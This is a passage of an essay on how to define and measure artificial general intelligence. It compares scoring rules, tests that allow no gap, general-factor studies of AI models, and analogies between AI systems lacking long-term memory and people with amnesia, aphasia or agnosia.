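The compromise also has problems. To keep the formula working when a score is 0, Fourati replaces the zero with a very small number, which is why his geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% and not 0. Making that number a thousand times smaller would cut the 16% in half, although nothing about GPT-5 would have changed. By my calculation, Fourati's measure would also give a system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth a little under 40%, about the same as a system that scored a little under 40% in everything. It is hard to believe that a system that excels in all but one ability and a system that is poor at every task are equally close to general intelligence.

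The choice of rule affects the running score more than the definition. No ability can earn more than ten points, so a system can average 100% only by getting full marks in all ten, and then every rule in the table also gives 100%. Fourati worries that a system could look general on the average while failing completely at something essential. That could happen if someone announced AGI at 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%, so under their definition, strength in one ability can't make up for a gap in another.

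Some comparisons don't depend on the rule either. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no sensible formula could rank it lower. The list of abilities is also fixed in advance, so nobody can drop memory from it after seeing the results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits definitions of this type with that advantage. The paper also points out that covering ten areas is not the same as coping with unfamiliar conditions within them.

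Percentile profiles can also mislead. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten of their faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the people in the sample. The system would beat half of them on each faculty, but many of those people would still be better than it at another. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be below the median on all ten.

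### Engines and workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to a high-performance engine whose horsepower depends on its weakest components. They thought several parts of the AI engine were badly defective in 2025, and that improving the others would not help much. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, and would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'", so they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

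The warning is more convincing than the engine analogy. An engine with no fuel pump doesn't run at all, but GPT-5 had no long-term memory by this measure and still got full marks in mathematics. The missing memory limited only the tasks that needed it. There may be a great many of those, since almost any job that lasts more than a day depends on remembering the day before, but we would have to examine the tasks to find out.

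Fourati has a different argument for the weakest-link view. People who score well on one mental ability tend to score well on others, and limits on working memory can restrict reasoning. Fourati infers that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere. The effect of working memory on reasoning supports this inference, at least for working memory, but the correlation between scores doesn't. Taller people tend to be heavier, yet a tall person can be light, and in the same way a correlation between two abilities doesn't show that one is impossible without the other.

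A further reason to take gaps seriously is that systems can hide them. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strength covers for a weakness. They describe two:

- **A huge working memory in place of long-term memory.** A developer can paste an entire codebase into a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The model then appears to know the project. But this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't stretch to tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.
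- **Search in place of reliable recall.** A model that invents facts can look them up instead. That reduces the errors, but the model still can't reliably use what it learned in training, and a database of documents is no substitute for a memory of its own experiences.

They fear that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. They suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights as it gains experience as a better solution.

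Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of what to test. They want to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools, and would allow any method of remembering that works. They argue that human "long-term" and "short-term" memory are mechanisms of the brain and may be irrelevant to AI. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

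The disagreement matters more now than it did for GPT-4 because many chatbots save notes from earlier conversations and load them into new ones. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to use the Oxford comma, and a week later it does so without a reminder, which is one of the memory tasks on the list. If the saved notes are part of the system, the chatbot has earned a point and GPT-5's score of zero is out of date. If they are an external tool, the tester should have turned them off. Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as their example of a tool to disable, which doesn't settle whether saved notes count as one.

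I think the answer depends on the purpose of the test. Someone taking a memory test shouldn't be allowed to write the phone number in a notebook, but someone being tested on whether they can do a job should be allowed to use one. The definition of AGI is closer to the job test because it concerns what a system can do, so a workaround should count to the extent that it works. Saved notes may preserve a user's punctuation preferences but not what an employee would learn in a month, and the tester can check both.

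The software around a model can greatly affect its test score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games, with the standard testing software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. This memory lasts only within a game, so it would earn no credit for long-term storage. But a tester who saw only the first score might have blamed the model for a weakness that came largely from the test's set-up.

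### Tests that allow no gap at all

Under Legg's two-stage test for minimal AGI, a single failure disqualifies a system, so there are no scores to average. Legg suggested something similar in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that if you can't, "with some effort", find a task on which the machine does worse than people, you have an AGI for all practical purposes. The 2025 version, which The Decoder describes as months of searching with full access to the system, is harder to pass because a longer search with better access will find more weaknesses.

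François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed a similar criterion in 2024. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 is the latest attempt to create such tasks. It gives players games without instructions, so they have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation.

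*Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reports that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people scored 100% and the leading models less than 1%. The gap had looked like a fundamental limitation, but less than six months later GPT-6 Astra had mostly closed it, or almost entirely closed it if one accepts the higher score.

That still wouldn't satisfy Chollet's criterion, because someone may be able to design another set of easy puzzles that defeats AI. Before Astra, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether scores would fall back to nearly zero on ARC-AGI-4, and whether anyone can speak of AGI while such a test remains to be designed. The author was baffled that models could solve mathematical research problems but struggle with a game he could figure out in a few minutes.

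These tests are attractive because a company can't prepare for them by training on a known list of questions. The requirement that each task be easy for ordinary people is also fairly modest. But a search can't cover every possible task, so it can never confirm that there is no easy task that the system fails. A team that finds none may have run out of time or imagination. Legg deals with this by adding "for all practical purposes", which seems reasonable.

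A more serious problem with the no-gap test is that people would fail it if machines chose the tasks. An AI could come up with tasks that are trivial for AI and hopeless for us, such as reading a novel in two seconds. We don't conclude from this that people lack general intelligence, so a gap between two kinds of mind isn't enough to show that one of them lacks it. Failing a no-gap test is therefore less informative than passing it, which would be a milestone because it would show that a machine can do everything ordinary people find easy.

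### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel generalize this point. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence can be superhuman at one thing and worse than a child at another, and can even combine brilliant insights with absurd mistakes in the same field. They expect this because AI systems are structured differently from brains, learn differently and didn't evolve to survive in the same world.

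Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the adversarial image. Researchers change a picture so slightly that people can't see the difference, and a program that normally recognises such pictures gives a ridiculous answer. Critics, including Marcus, took these errors as evidence that the programs had only a superficial grasp of what they were classifying. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that both the programs and people have blind spots. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and nobody treats them as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

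Therefore, neither a bizarre failure on one or a few tasks nor an excellent score on one kind of test shows whether a system has general intelligence.

Their objection to a single overall number applies even to formulas that penalize serious incompetence, because an equally plausible formula could give a very different answer. Fourati's measure is one such formula, and the choice to average over values of *p* from −1 to 1 illustrates the problem. Fourati accepts part of the criticism and says no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

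The objection to a single scale seems right to me. It undermines statements such as "57% of the way to AGI", which sound like measurements of distance. But it doesn't affect a profile of ten separate scores, or a comparison like the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4, where one system is at least as good as the other at everything.

The argument about odd failures works best for small, isolated ones. An optical illusion affects how a person sees a few unusual images, but not the rest of their life. GPT-5's zero for memory storage means it failed every task in a category that affects a huge range of ordinary activities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel judge generality by the range of goals a system can achieve, so by their definition a gap that puts a large share of goals out of reach makes a system less general. They would add that this is a matter of degree, with no point at which a system must stop counting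 as general. They would rather give up the labels "narrow AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence".

If AI's mix of strengths and weaknesses remains unlike that of humans, people will probably always do something better. A definition that allows no gaps might then never apply, even to a system that far surpasses people at almost everything else.

### A general factor in AI models

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale would be easier to defend if one real, measurable capacity explained success at many different tasks. In people, the usual candidate is *g*. Researchers have started to look for an equivalent in AI by treating models like people taking a set of tests.

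Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though many scores were missing. He then used a standard statistical method to find the single combined score that best accounts for the differences between models. If models that did better on one test always did proportionally better on all the others, this score would account for 100% of the variance in scores. In human studies, the figure is usually 40% to 60%. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, it was 90%. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found about 66%.

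By this measure AI models have a stronger general factor than people do. But some of the 90% arises because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies design them with well-known benchmarks in mind. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence", because it looked more like accumulated knowledge and skill than an ability to solve new problems.

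The factor may also be weakening. Using four of the benchmarks, Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. He takes this as a sign that models' abilities are becoming more diverse, but acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish anything. When he added models one at a time to a growing pool, the figure stayed above 90% throughout. Older benchmarks also stop separating models once they all do well, which can weaken correlations without any change in the models. I would treat the decline as a possibility to check with more data.

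Even a very strong factor would reveal little about gaps, because it describes how models differ from each other rather than from people. If every model scores zero on long-term memory, memory contributes nothing to those differences, so the statistics can't detect the problem. None of the benchmarks behind the 90% figure tested long-term memory. The factor does show that a model better at mathematics than its rivals is probably better at coding too. That makes a single number a fair summary of those tests, but it gives no reason to expect a model that is good at both to have long-term memory.

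### Which gaps matter?

A mind can have general intelligence despite a gap in one ability. A blind adult obviously has general intelligence, but would score zero for visual processing on the AGI score and lose marks in other categories too. Burnell and colleagues say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Smaller gaps are common. Hendrycks and colleagues split their ten abilities into 47 parts, and GPT-5 scored zero on 18 of them. One was judging music, on which a tone-deaf person might also score zero. Dividing the mind into more parts gives more people a zero somewhere, so a rule based on the lowest score becomes stricter with each part added.

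Burnell and colleagues say that a system which lags behind people in even one of their ten faculties clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. That is true if matching it means covering the full human range. But the system could still have general intelligence, just as a person who lagged behind in one faculty could. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers still need to find out how much each faculty matters for practical work.

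What a gap prevents matters more than its size. A system that can't tell whether two rhythms match will be bad at drumming but little else. Other gaps limit many abilities, because the missing ability is one that a mind uses to acquire or replace others. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, says in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* that the foundation defines intelligence as "your ability to learn new things". A person who can't learn is limited to what they already know, even if they know a lot. Being able to learn would let them make up for many other deficiencies by taking lessons, finding a tool or working out another way to do the job.

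This suggests that a gap should disqualify a system if it prevents the system from learning or handling new problems, and that other gaps should count against a system only in proportion to the tasks they affect. This rule is less exact than a score, and people will disagree about particular cases. But it explains why blindness and tone-deafness don't disqualify anyone, and why a chess computer doesn't qualify however well it plays. It also fits the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which required AGI to learn to solve new problems.

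The weights in the AGI score don't follow this idea. Speed is worth 10%, while adaptation, the ability to infer a hidden rule from feedback, is worth only 1%. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which is tested with a card-sorting game where the player has to work out the sorting rule after hearing only "right" or "wrong". A system could therefore score 99% while lacking one of the most important abilities for dealing with an unfamiliar situation. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable. They also link adaptation to ARC-AGI-3, so Astra's results suggest that the gap has narrowed since 2025.

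Memory is harder to classify. Burnell and colleagues separate learning, which is acquiring something new, from memory, which is keeping it. GPT-5 could learn an invented game from an explanation and play it while the explanation was still in the conversation, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. It therefore couldn't build on a solution in a later session or learn a job the way a new employee does. That gap disqualifies it if general intelligence includes getting better with experience. If reasoning well about the problem at hand is enough, the gap is only a severe handicap, similar to the one some people with amnesia live with.

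## What do people with brain damage show about such gaps?

Some people with amnesia can't remember what they did this morning but can still hold a conversation, reason and solve unfamiliar problems. Hardly anyone would say that they lack general intelligence. A few writers have used such cases to argue about AI, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who loses one mental ability through injury can still have general intelligence.
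2. Some of the things that AI systems can't do resemble such losses.
3. A gap that is compatible with general intelligence in a person is also compatible with it in a machine.
4. So these gaps don't, on their own, disqualify a machine.

The evidence from brain damage rebuts the claim that a system without long-term memory can't be AGI. It doesn't show that any particular system qualifies, since a pocket calculator also lacks long-term memory and nobody thinks it is intelligent.

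### Who makes the comparison

In a Daily Nous discussion of the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues, David Duffy wrote that language models mimic several neurological conditions. Their vague memories and failure to recall earlier conversations reminded Duffy of Korsakoff's syndrome. *Looking beyond the hippocampus* describes this as a form of amnesia, found in some people with alcoholism, in which a person forgets events from before the illness and can't remember new ones. Duffy doesn't think such deficits mean a lack of general intelligence.

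Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "amnesia" for nearly the opposite purpose, to argue that a model without long-term memory is badly impaired because it has to relearn the context in every interaction. They require full marks for memory storage, so a person with severe amnesia would fall short of their threshold. They are defining AGI rather than judging people, so they don't have to say that this person lacks general intelligence, but they do require a machine to store new memories before they call it generally intelligent, which most of us don't require of a person.

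Chen and colleagues use the physicist Stephen Hawking to answer the objection that general intelligence needs a body. They point out that he dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, yet his "physical limitations in no way diminished his intelligence". Hawking had motor neurone disease, which took away his movement and speech. He is a good counterexample to any definition that requires physical skill, but he hadn't lost a mental ability such as memory.

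Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that Hawking was not disembodied. He was a living person who pursued his own aims, with technological help for most of his adult life. As Conner understands them, people who think general intelligence needs a body often mean that it needs feedback from an environment and the ability to adapt to it. Hawking had both. Conner seems right, so the example shows only that a person can be intelligent while barely able to move. A chatbot also gets feedback of a kind, from its users and from the programs it runs, but we can't learn from Hawking's life whether that is enough.

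Daniel Story noticed a different problem with Chen and colleagues' starting idea, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If controlling a body is partly a cognitive task, a system without a body fails at some of these tasks. The word "almost" allows for some failures, and other definitions avoid the problem by leaving out physical tasks.

### Amnesia and intelligence tests

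Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008, is the best-known person with amnesia. Severe epilepsy left him unable to work, and in September 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed part of the inner temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* calls the procedure experimental. The surgery made his seizures less severe, but he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events.

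*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports tests of Molaison from April 1955. He gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He had been talking to a doctor just before he came into the room, but he denied that anyone had spoken to him. When the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to learn pairs of unrelated words, he scored zero on the hard pairs and didn't improve with practice. But his IQ was 112, compared with 104 shortly before the operation, and a long series of tests found nothing wrong with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. A rise of eight points on one retest means little, but there was no sign that his IQ had fallen.

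Scoville had performed similar operations on people in psychiatric hospitals, and Milner tested them too. The memory quotient in the table is a memory score on a scale like that of IQ, with an average of 100.

| Person | How far back the removal went | IQ | Memory quotient | Later life or condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H.M. | 8 cm | 112 | 67 | Remembered nothing since the operation |
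| D.C. | About 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 | Didn't know that he had had an operation |
| M.R. | About 5 cm | 123 | 81 | Went home to her family; forgot many daily events |
| I.S. | 4 cm, sparing the hippocampus | 122 | 125 | Lived at home with her husband; normal social life |

The more of the hippocampus the surgeon had removed, the worse the person's memory was, but IQ scores didn't follow this pattern. The last three people had long histories of severe mental illness, so their scores are harder to interpret than Molaison's. I.S. is still a useful comparison because her memory was excellent after a similar operation that spared her hippocampus.

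D.C., a former doctor, told Milner that the hospital was unfamiliar because he had arrived only the night before, but he had been there for six weeks. He drew a dog and an elephant for her and half an hour later didn't recognise the drawings as his own. His explanation for the unfamiliar hospital was sensible but false, rather like the answers that language models invent. One commenter on Daily Nous thought that such errors set models apart from people, since a philosophy professor can roughly describe the limits of their own knowledge. Most people can, and M.R. knew that her memory was poor and found it embarrassing, but D.C., who had an IQ of 122, apparently couldn't.

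Molaison's IQ stayed high. It was 116 at the age of 44 and 112 at 71 or 72, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*. But the same paper argues that he also had problems with language, and *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* says only that the other abilities of such patients "initially seemed to remain intact". So Molaison may not have been a perfect example of losing one ability and keeping the rest. The seven people with hippocampal damage in a later study, *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients*, are closer to one. They had severe memory impairments, an average IQ of 105 and no problems in any other area of cognition.

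Researchers look for people like these because their damage is so limited, so we can't estimate from these studies how often amnesia leaves intelligence intact. But the first premise is only that this can happen, and a few well-studied people are enough to show that.

IQ tests hardly measure the kind of memory that amnesia impairs. No question on them lasts more than a few minutes, and nobody has to remember one question to answer the next. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a 24-year-old man whose verbal IQ was 116 after an illness had damaged his hippocampus. He had to give up his PhD because of his memory. His IQ score was presumably a fair measure of how well he could reason, but nobody could have told from it that he couldn't finish a project lasting years. A test of an AI system that left out long-term memory would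 mislead an employer in the same way.

Even so, it would be absurd to say that Molaison had lost his general intelligence. This is a problem for the idea that a gap disqualifies a system if it prevents learning. Molaison couldn't learn a new doctor's name, but he could understand a new problem and reason about it while it was in front of him. According to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*, he also picked up new motor skills and learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room every day. His case suggests that general intelligence depends on being able to work out something new, and that a person can still have it after losing most of the ability to remember the result.

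### Losing language or recognition

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. In the most severe cases, people can barely understand or produce a sentence. If reasoning were silent talking, these people should be unable to reason.

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their fifties who had severe aphasia. The men heard or read sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between two pictures, one of which showed the lion killing the man. They did no better than chance. Yet they had little trouble with the same kind of distinction in arithmetic, where 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in a different order. Out of 40 such subtractions, the three men got 40, 35 and 37 right.

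The men could also do number tasks that seem to need something like grammar. Each man tried 64 expressions with brackets, some with brackets inside brackets. They got 45, 52 and 43 right, and very few of their mistakes came from ignoring the brackets. In another task, they wrote a number between 1 and 2, then a bigger one that was still less than 2, and so on. Two did this almost perfectly, and the third got 19 out of 30.

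Their arithmetic was not fully intact, however. Out of 80 basic problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the three men got 76, 59 and 72 right. The one who got 59 had been a university professor with advanced mathematical knowledge, so he had probably lost some of his ability. Varley and colleagues showed that exact calculation can survive without grammar, but not that aphasia leaves mathematical ability unaffected.

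The more recent *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested logic in two people with profound aphasia, S.A. and G.S. S.A., now 78, seems to be a man from the 2005 study. The participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to work out the rule. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of people without aphasia. On a standard test of visual patterns, S.A. and G.S. scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age.

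Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of healthy adults solving logic problems. The areas that respond to language showed little or no extra activity when the logic became harder. Other areas became more active, and which ones varied with the kind of reasoning.

Some larger studies suggest the opposite. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, examined the records of 81 people who had had a stroke in the left half of the brain. All had taken a card-sorting test like the one on which GPT-5 scored zero, in which a hidden rule changes without warning. The 46 people with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six rounds, and the 35 without it completed 4.4. The people who had the most trouble understanding language did worst.

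People with aphasia usually have more brain damage than those without it, and in this study their damaged area was more than three times as large on average. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for its size and still found a difference, but that adjustment doesn't account for where the damage is. Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas that do other things, and that a stroke often damages both. They consider it more informative when someone loses one ability and keeps another than when two abilities decline together.

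That reply is good enough for the first premise. Two people who reason well with almost no grammar show that such reasoning is possible, whatever happens to most people with aphasia. But two cases are very few to generalize from, and the results of Baldo and colleagues are a reason not to assume that reasoning always survives.

S.A. and G.S. show that people can reason well with little fluent speech. Language models are unusually good at language and have no obvious weakness resembling aphasia, but they might be fluent without reasoning well. A machine's fluency is therefore not good evidence of how well it reasons, though it is easy to treat it as proof because fluent speech and good reasoning go together so reliably in daily life.

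Visual agnosia is more like a gap that AI systems have had. People with this condition can see but don't recognise objects by sight, though they can still think about those objects and often identify them in some other way. Someone might look at a key without knowing what it is, then name it immediately on picking it up. In a famous case from the early 1990s, a woman known as D.F. couldn't say which way a slot was turned but could post a card through it without difficulty. GPT-5's results were similar in one respect, as Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for mathematics but half marks for perceiving images and none for reasoning about them.

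### Injuries that lower general ability

Some brain injuries impair more than one mental ability. Gläscher and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, studied 241 people with damage to limited parts of the brain. They used many mental tests to calculate each person's score on the general factor, *g*. They then divided the brain into thousands of small cubes and checked, for each cube, whether people with damage there had lower scores than people without it.

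In the study, low *g* scores went with damage to a fairly small network in the frontal and parietal areas, towards the front and the upper back of the brain. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, says in Caltech's account that *g* might have depended on the brain as a whole, in which case the location of the damage wouldn't have mattered much. He connects the finding with a theory that general intelligence depends on bringing together several kinds of processing, including working memory. In *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, Barbey, Colom and colleagues used the same method with 182 people and also linked lower *g* to damage in a distributed network. They found the same for executive function, which includes planning and switching between tasks.

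An ordinary IQ score can miss this kind of loss. In the 1990s the neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues described people with frontal damage who still scored high on a standard IQ test, much of which draws on knowledge learned years before. They did much worse on puzzles that required working out something new. Duncan later gave the name "multiple demand network" to a set of frontal and parietal areas that become active during many different hard tasks. Kean and colleagues note that damage to this network is associated with lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The number rules and visual patterns in their study strongly activated the network.

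Someone whose *g* falls after an injury still has general intelligence, just as someone who has always scored below average does. But their loss differs from that of Molaison, who did badly on tasks that needed new memories and well on nearly everything else. Severe damage to the frontal and parietal network may worsen performance on tasks that have little in common except that they are hard or unfamiliar.

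This provides a much-needed test of the second premise. To find out whether a gap in an AI system is like amnesia, a tester can give the system tasks that don't seem to need the missing ability and see how well it does. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics, despite zero for memory storage, fit the pattern of amnesia. GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning in 2023 was a different kind of gap, because a system that can't work out new problems will have trouble in every subject.

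### What the patients had before their injuries

Everyone described so far, except perhaps some people with agnosia, had decades of normal learning before their brain damage. Molaison had 27 years of memories and skills to draw on. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, K.C. kept most of the facts he had learned before the 1981 motorcycle accident that caused his amnesia. Varley and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the "mature cognitive system". They accept that children may need number words, and perhaps grammar, to learn mathematics, even if adults can later manage without them.

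The case of a woman known as Chelsea suggests that this caution is justified. She was born with severe hearing loss and had no access to language until she got hearing aids at 32. Baldo and colleagues found that she scored in the average range or above on several visual tests but had great difficulty with reasoning. On one set of pattern puzzles, she solved every item that needed only a visual match and 20% of those that needed her to work out a relationship. She had also had no schooling, so it is hard to be sure that her lack of language caused this difficulty. Before the testing, Chelsea had run household chores and looked after younger brothers and sisters, so her low puzzle scores clearly did not reflect everything she could do.

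AI systems also learn a great deal before anyone uses them. Language models gain their knowledge and skills in training, and most then stop learning in any lasting way. When Molaison answered in 1955 that it was March 1953, he closely resembled a model with no information from after its training ended. So the objection that the patients had learned before their brain damage doesn't defeat the analogy by itself.

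The analogy between Molaison and a model that can't learn after training depends on what the model has already learned. If training gave it abilities as broad as an adult's, losing the ability to add to them might be like Molaison's loss. If training left large gaps, the model has no way to fill them. Molaison could get through much of an ordinary day on what he already knew about the world in 1953, but a model in an unfamiliar job might need to learn things that neither its training nor the current conversation contains.

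In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with amnesia from hippocampal damage that dated from birth or childhood. They had poor memory for daily events, but they had learned to speak and read, and they went to mainstream schools. Their cases show that a person can develop general intelligence without a normal memory for events. But the three could store facts, which GPT-5 could not do from one session to the next, so their cases don't show that a mind could develop without any lasting memory.

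The comparison is loose in other ways too. Molaison could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds, while a model can work with a whole book as long as the text stays in its context window. But he could still acquire motor skills, and his personality and motivation were intact. "Amnesia" is a helpful word for one thing a model can't do, but it doesn't describe the model as a whole.

### Several gaps at once

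Evidence that general intelligence can survive the loss of memory, or the loss of visual recognition, doesn't show that it can survive both losses together with several others. Similarly, people can live without one kidney, but not without both unless they get treatment.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no marks for memory storage, avoiding invented facts, visual reasoning or working out a hidden rule from feedback. No person in these studies had all of those gaps. The argument applies only to each gap on its own, and the whole set might disqualify a system even if no single gap does. Someone defending the system would need to show what it can still do despite all of them, and that defence would rest on the system's abilities rather than on Molaison's case.

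Another difference critics can raise is that people with severe amnesia often need someone to keep track of their appointments, medicines and money. Molaison didn't recognise the hospital staff and couldn't find his way to the bathroom there, and D.C. couldn't find his way to bed. An AI system that needed as much supervision would be a poor replacement for an employee.

But needing help is a bad measure of intelligence, as Hawking, who needed a great deal of it, shows. A.Z., a woman in Scoville and Milner's study, had a moderately severe memory loss but earned her living as a domestic worker. Two days after starting at a new house, she could give its address and describe the furniture, although she hadn't yet learned her employer's name. How independently people live depends on their job, their family and the help around them as well as on their abilities. Independence matters more under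 a definition like the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems. A system with severe amnesia could fail to meet that definition even if it was generally intelligent, so the brain-damage argument does little against definitions based on jobs.

### Knowing what kind of system it is

When doctors met Molaison, they already knew that he had a human brain, most of which still worked, so nobody had to infer from his test scores that he could think. But people disagree about whether an AI system has any general intelligence at all, with or without gaps. Calling an AI system's gap "amnesia" can hide this disagreement, because the word suggests a complete mind that has lost something.

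Tim Maudlin explains in comments on Daily Nous why this background knowledge matters. In his view, we understand intelligence from our own case and attribute it to others when we have good reason to think they are doing something similar. Inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, so it should use everything we know about the source of the behaviour. He doesn't restrict intelligence to humans or even to life as we know it. He thinks the inference would be much more plausible for a silicon-based alien than for a computer built by a large team of engineers, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

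Another commenter asked whether Maudlin would ever count a very different system as intelligent purely because it performed well. Maudlin said no, and returned to his example of the look-up table, which would produce the right output without intelligence.

The first of two good replies is that the brain-damage argument doesn't depend on output proving intelligence. If a critic says that *nothing* without long-term memory can be generally intelligent, Molaison is a counterexample, whatever machines are like inside. The critic can limit the claim to machines, but then has to explain why memory should be essential in a machine when it isn't in a person.

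The second reply concerns the table. Maudlin says that the only intelligence belongs to the people who programmed it, which is plausible because somebody had to put in all the answers. This is much less plausible for a system that solves a problem whose answer its builders didn't know. The example still shows that good output doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But scientists rarely have such a guarantee, and by Maudlin's own appeal to the best explanation, performance on new problems can count as evidence, perhaps very strong evidence.

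The third premise is therefore weaker than it looks. A gap that is compatible with general intelligence in a person could also be compatible with it in a machine, but it can be stronger evidence against general intelligence in the machine. If a man known to be a good engineer can't remember yesterday, his amnesia doesn't cast doubt on his ability to reason, whereas the same failure in a new kind of machine is one more reason to check whether its other successes come from the abilities they seem to show.

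Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, would object to comparing people with brain damage to machines by looking at what each fails to do. He holds that intelligence is a capacity that belongs to human nature, and that even severe brain damage blocks its use without removing it, just as a pianist with a broken hand still knows how to play. A machine with the same test results may never have had the capacity at all.

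A person can have an ability that a test fails to detect, just as people keep their intelligence while they sleep. Evelina Fedorenko, who worked on the Kean study, explains in Scientific American that when researchers test people with the most severe aphasia, they have to give even the instructions without words. If they had used spoken questions, S.A. and G.S. might have appeared unable to reason.

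Fedorenko's method works because the ability shows up once researchers find the right test. Feser's claim goes further and would apply even to a person who could never again do anything intelligent under any conditions. It may be a good account of human nature, but it can't help anyone decide whether a machine has general intelligence, because it separates having the capacity from every possible sign of it. Someone who accepts Feser's view can still use most definitions of AGI, which describe what a system can do, as long as they don't assume that a machine that meets the definition has the same capacity as a human.

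### Disability and intelligence

Comparing AI with people who have disabilities can easily insult them. It can suggest that a person with amnesia or aphasia is like a faulty machine, or that a disability makes someone less intelligent. The evidence from aphasia contradicts the second idea, though people with aphasia meet strangers who believe it. MIT's *Separating logic and language*, an article about the work of Kean and colleagues, says that trouble with language doesn't indicate how smart or capable someone is, and that this also applies to non-native speakers of English.

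The term "savant" is more disputed. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "savant systems" for AI that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with much of what she says about these systems but have reservations about the name. It comes from "savant syndrome", which replaced an openly offensive phrase for extraordinary skill in someone with a cognitive or developmental disability. The syndrome isn't a diagnosis in the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders.

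Many autistic people find the concept of a savant deeply problematic because others have often stereotyped them as savants. Savant abilities may be more common among autistic people than in the general population, but people tend to exaggerate the connection. Many highly intelligent autistic people have no significant cognitive deficit, and some people described as savants aren't autistic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Joseph Straus, who recommends treating such abilities as part of normal human variation rather than as a superhuman skill attached to an unfortunate disability.

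Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own term, "strange intelligence", avoids naming a group of people, but they still say that AI systems resemble "nonhuman animals and neuroatypical people" in combining skills and deficits in unfamiliar patterns. They mean this as a defence, because they argue that an unfamiliar pattern is not an inferior one. However, only the pattern of scores is similar. An autistic person has a human brain and a human childhood, and has far more in common with any other person than with a language model.

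## Do the systems of 2026 meet a human-level definition?

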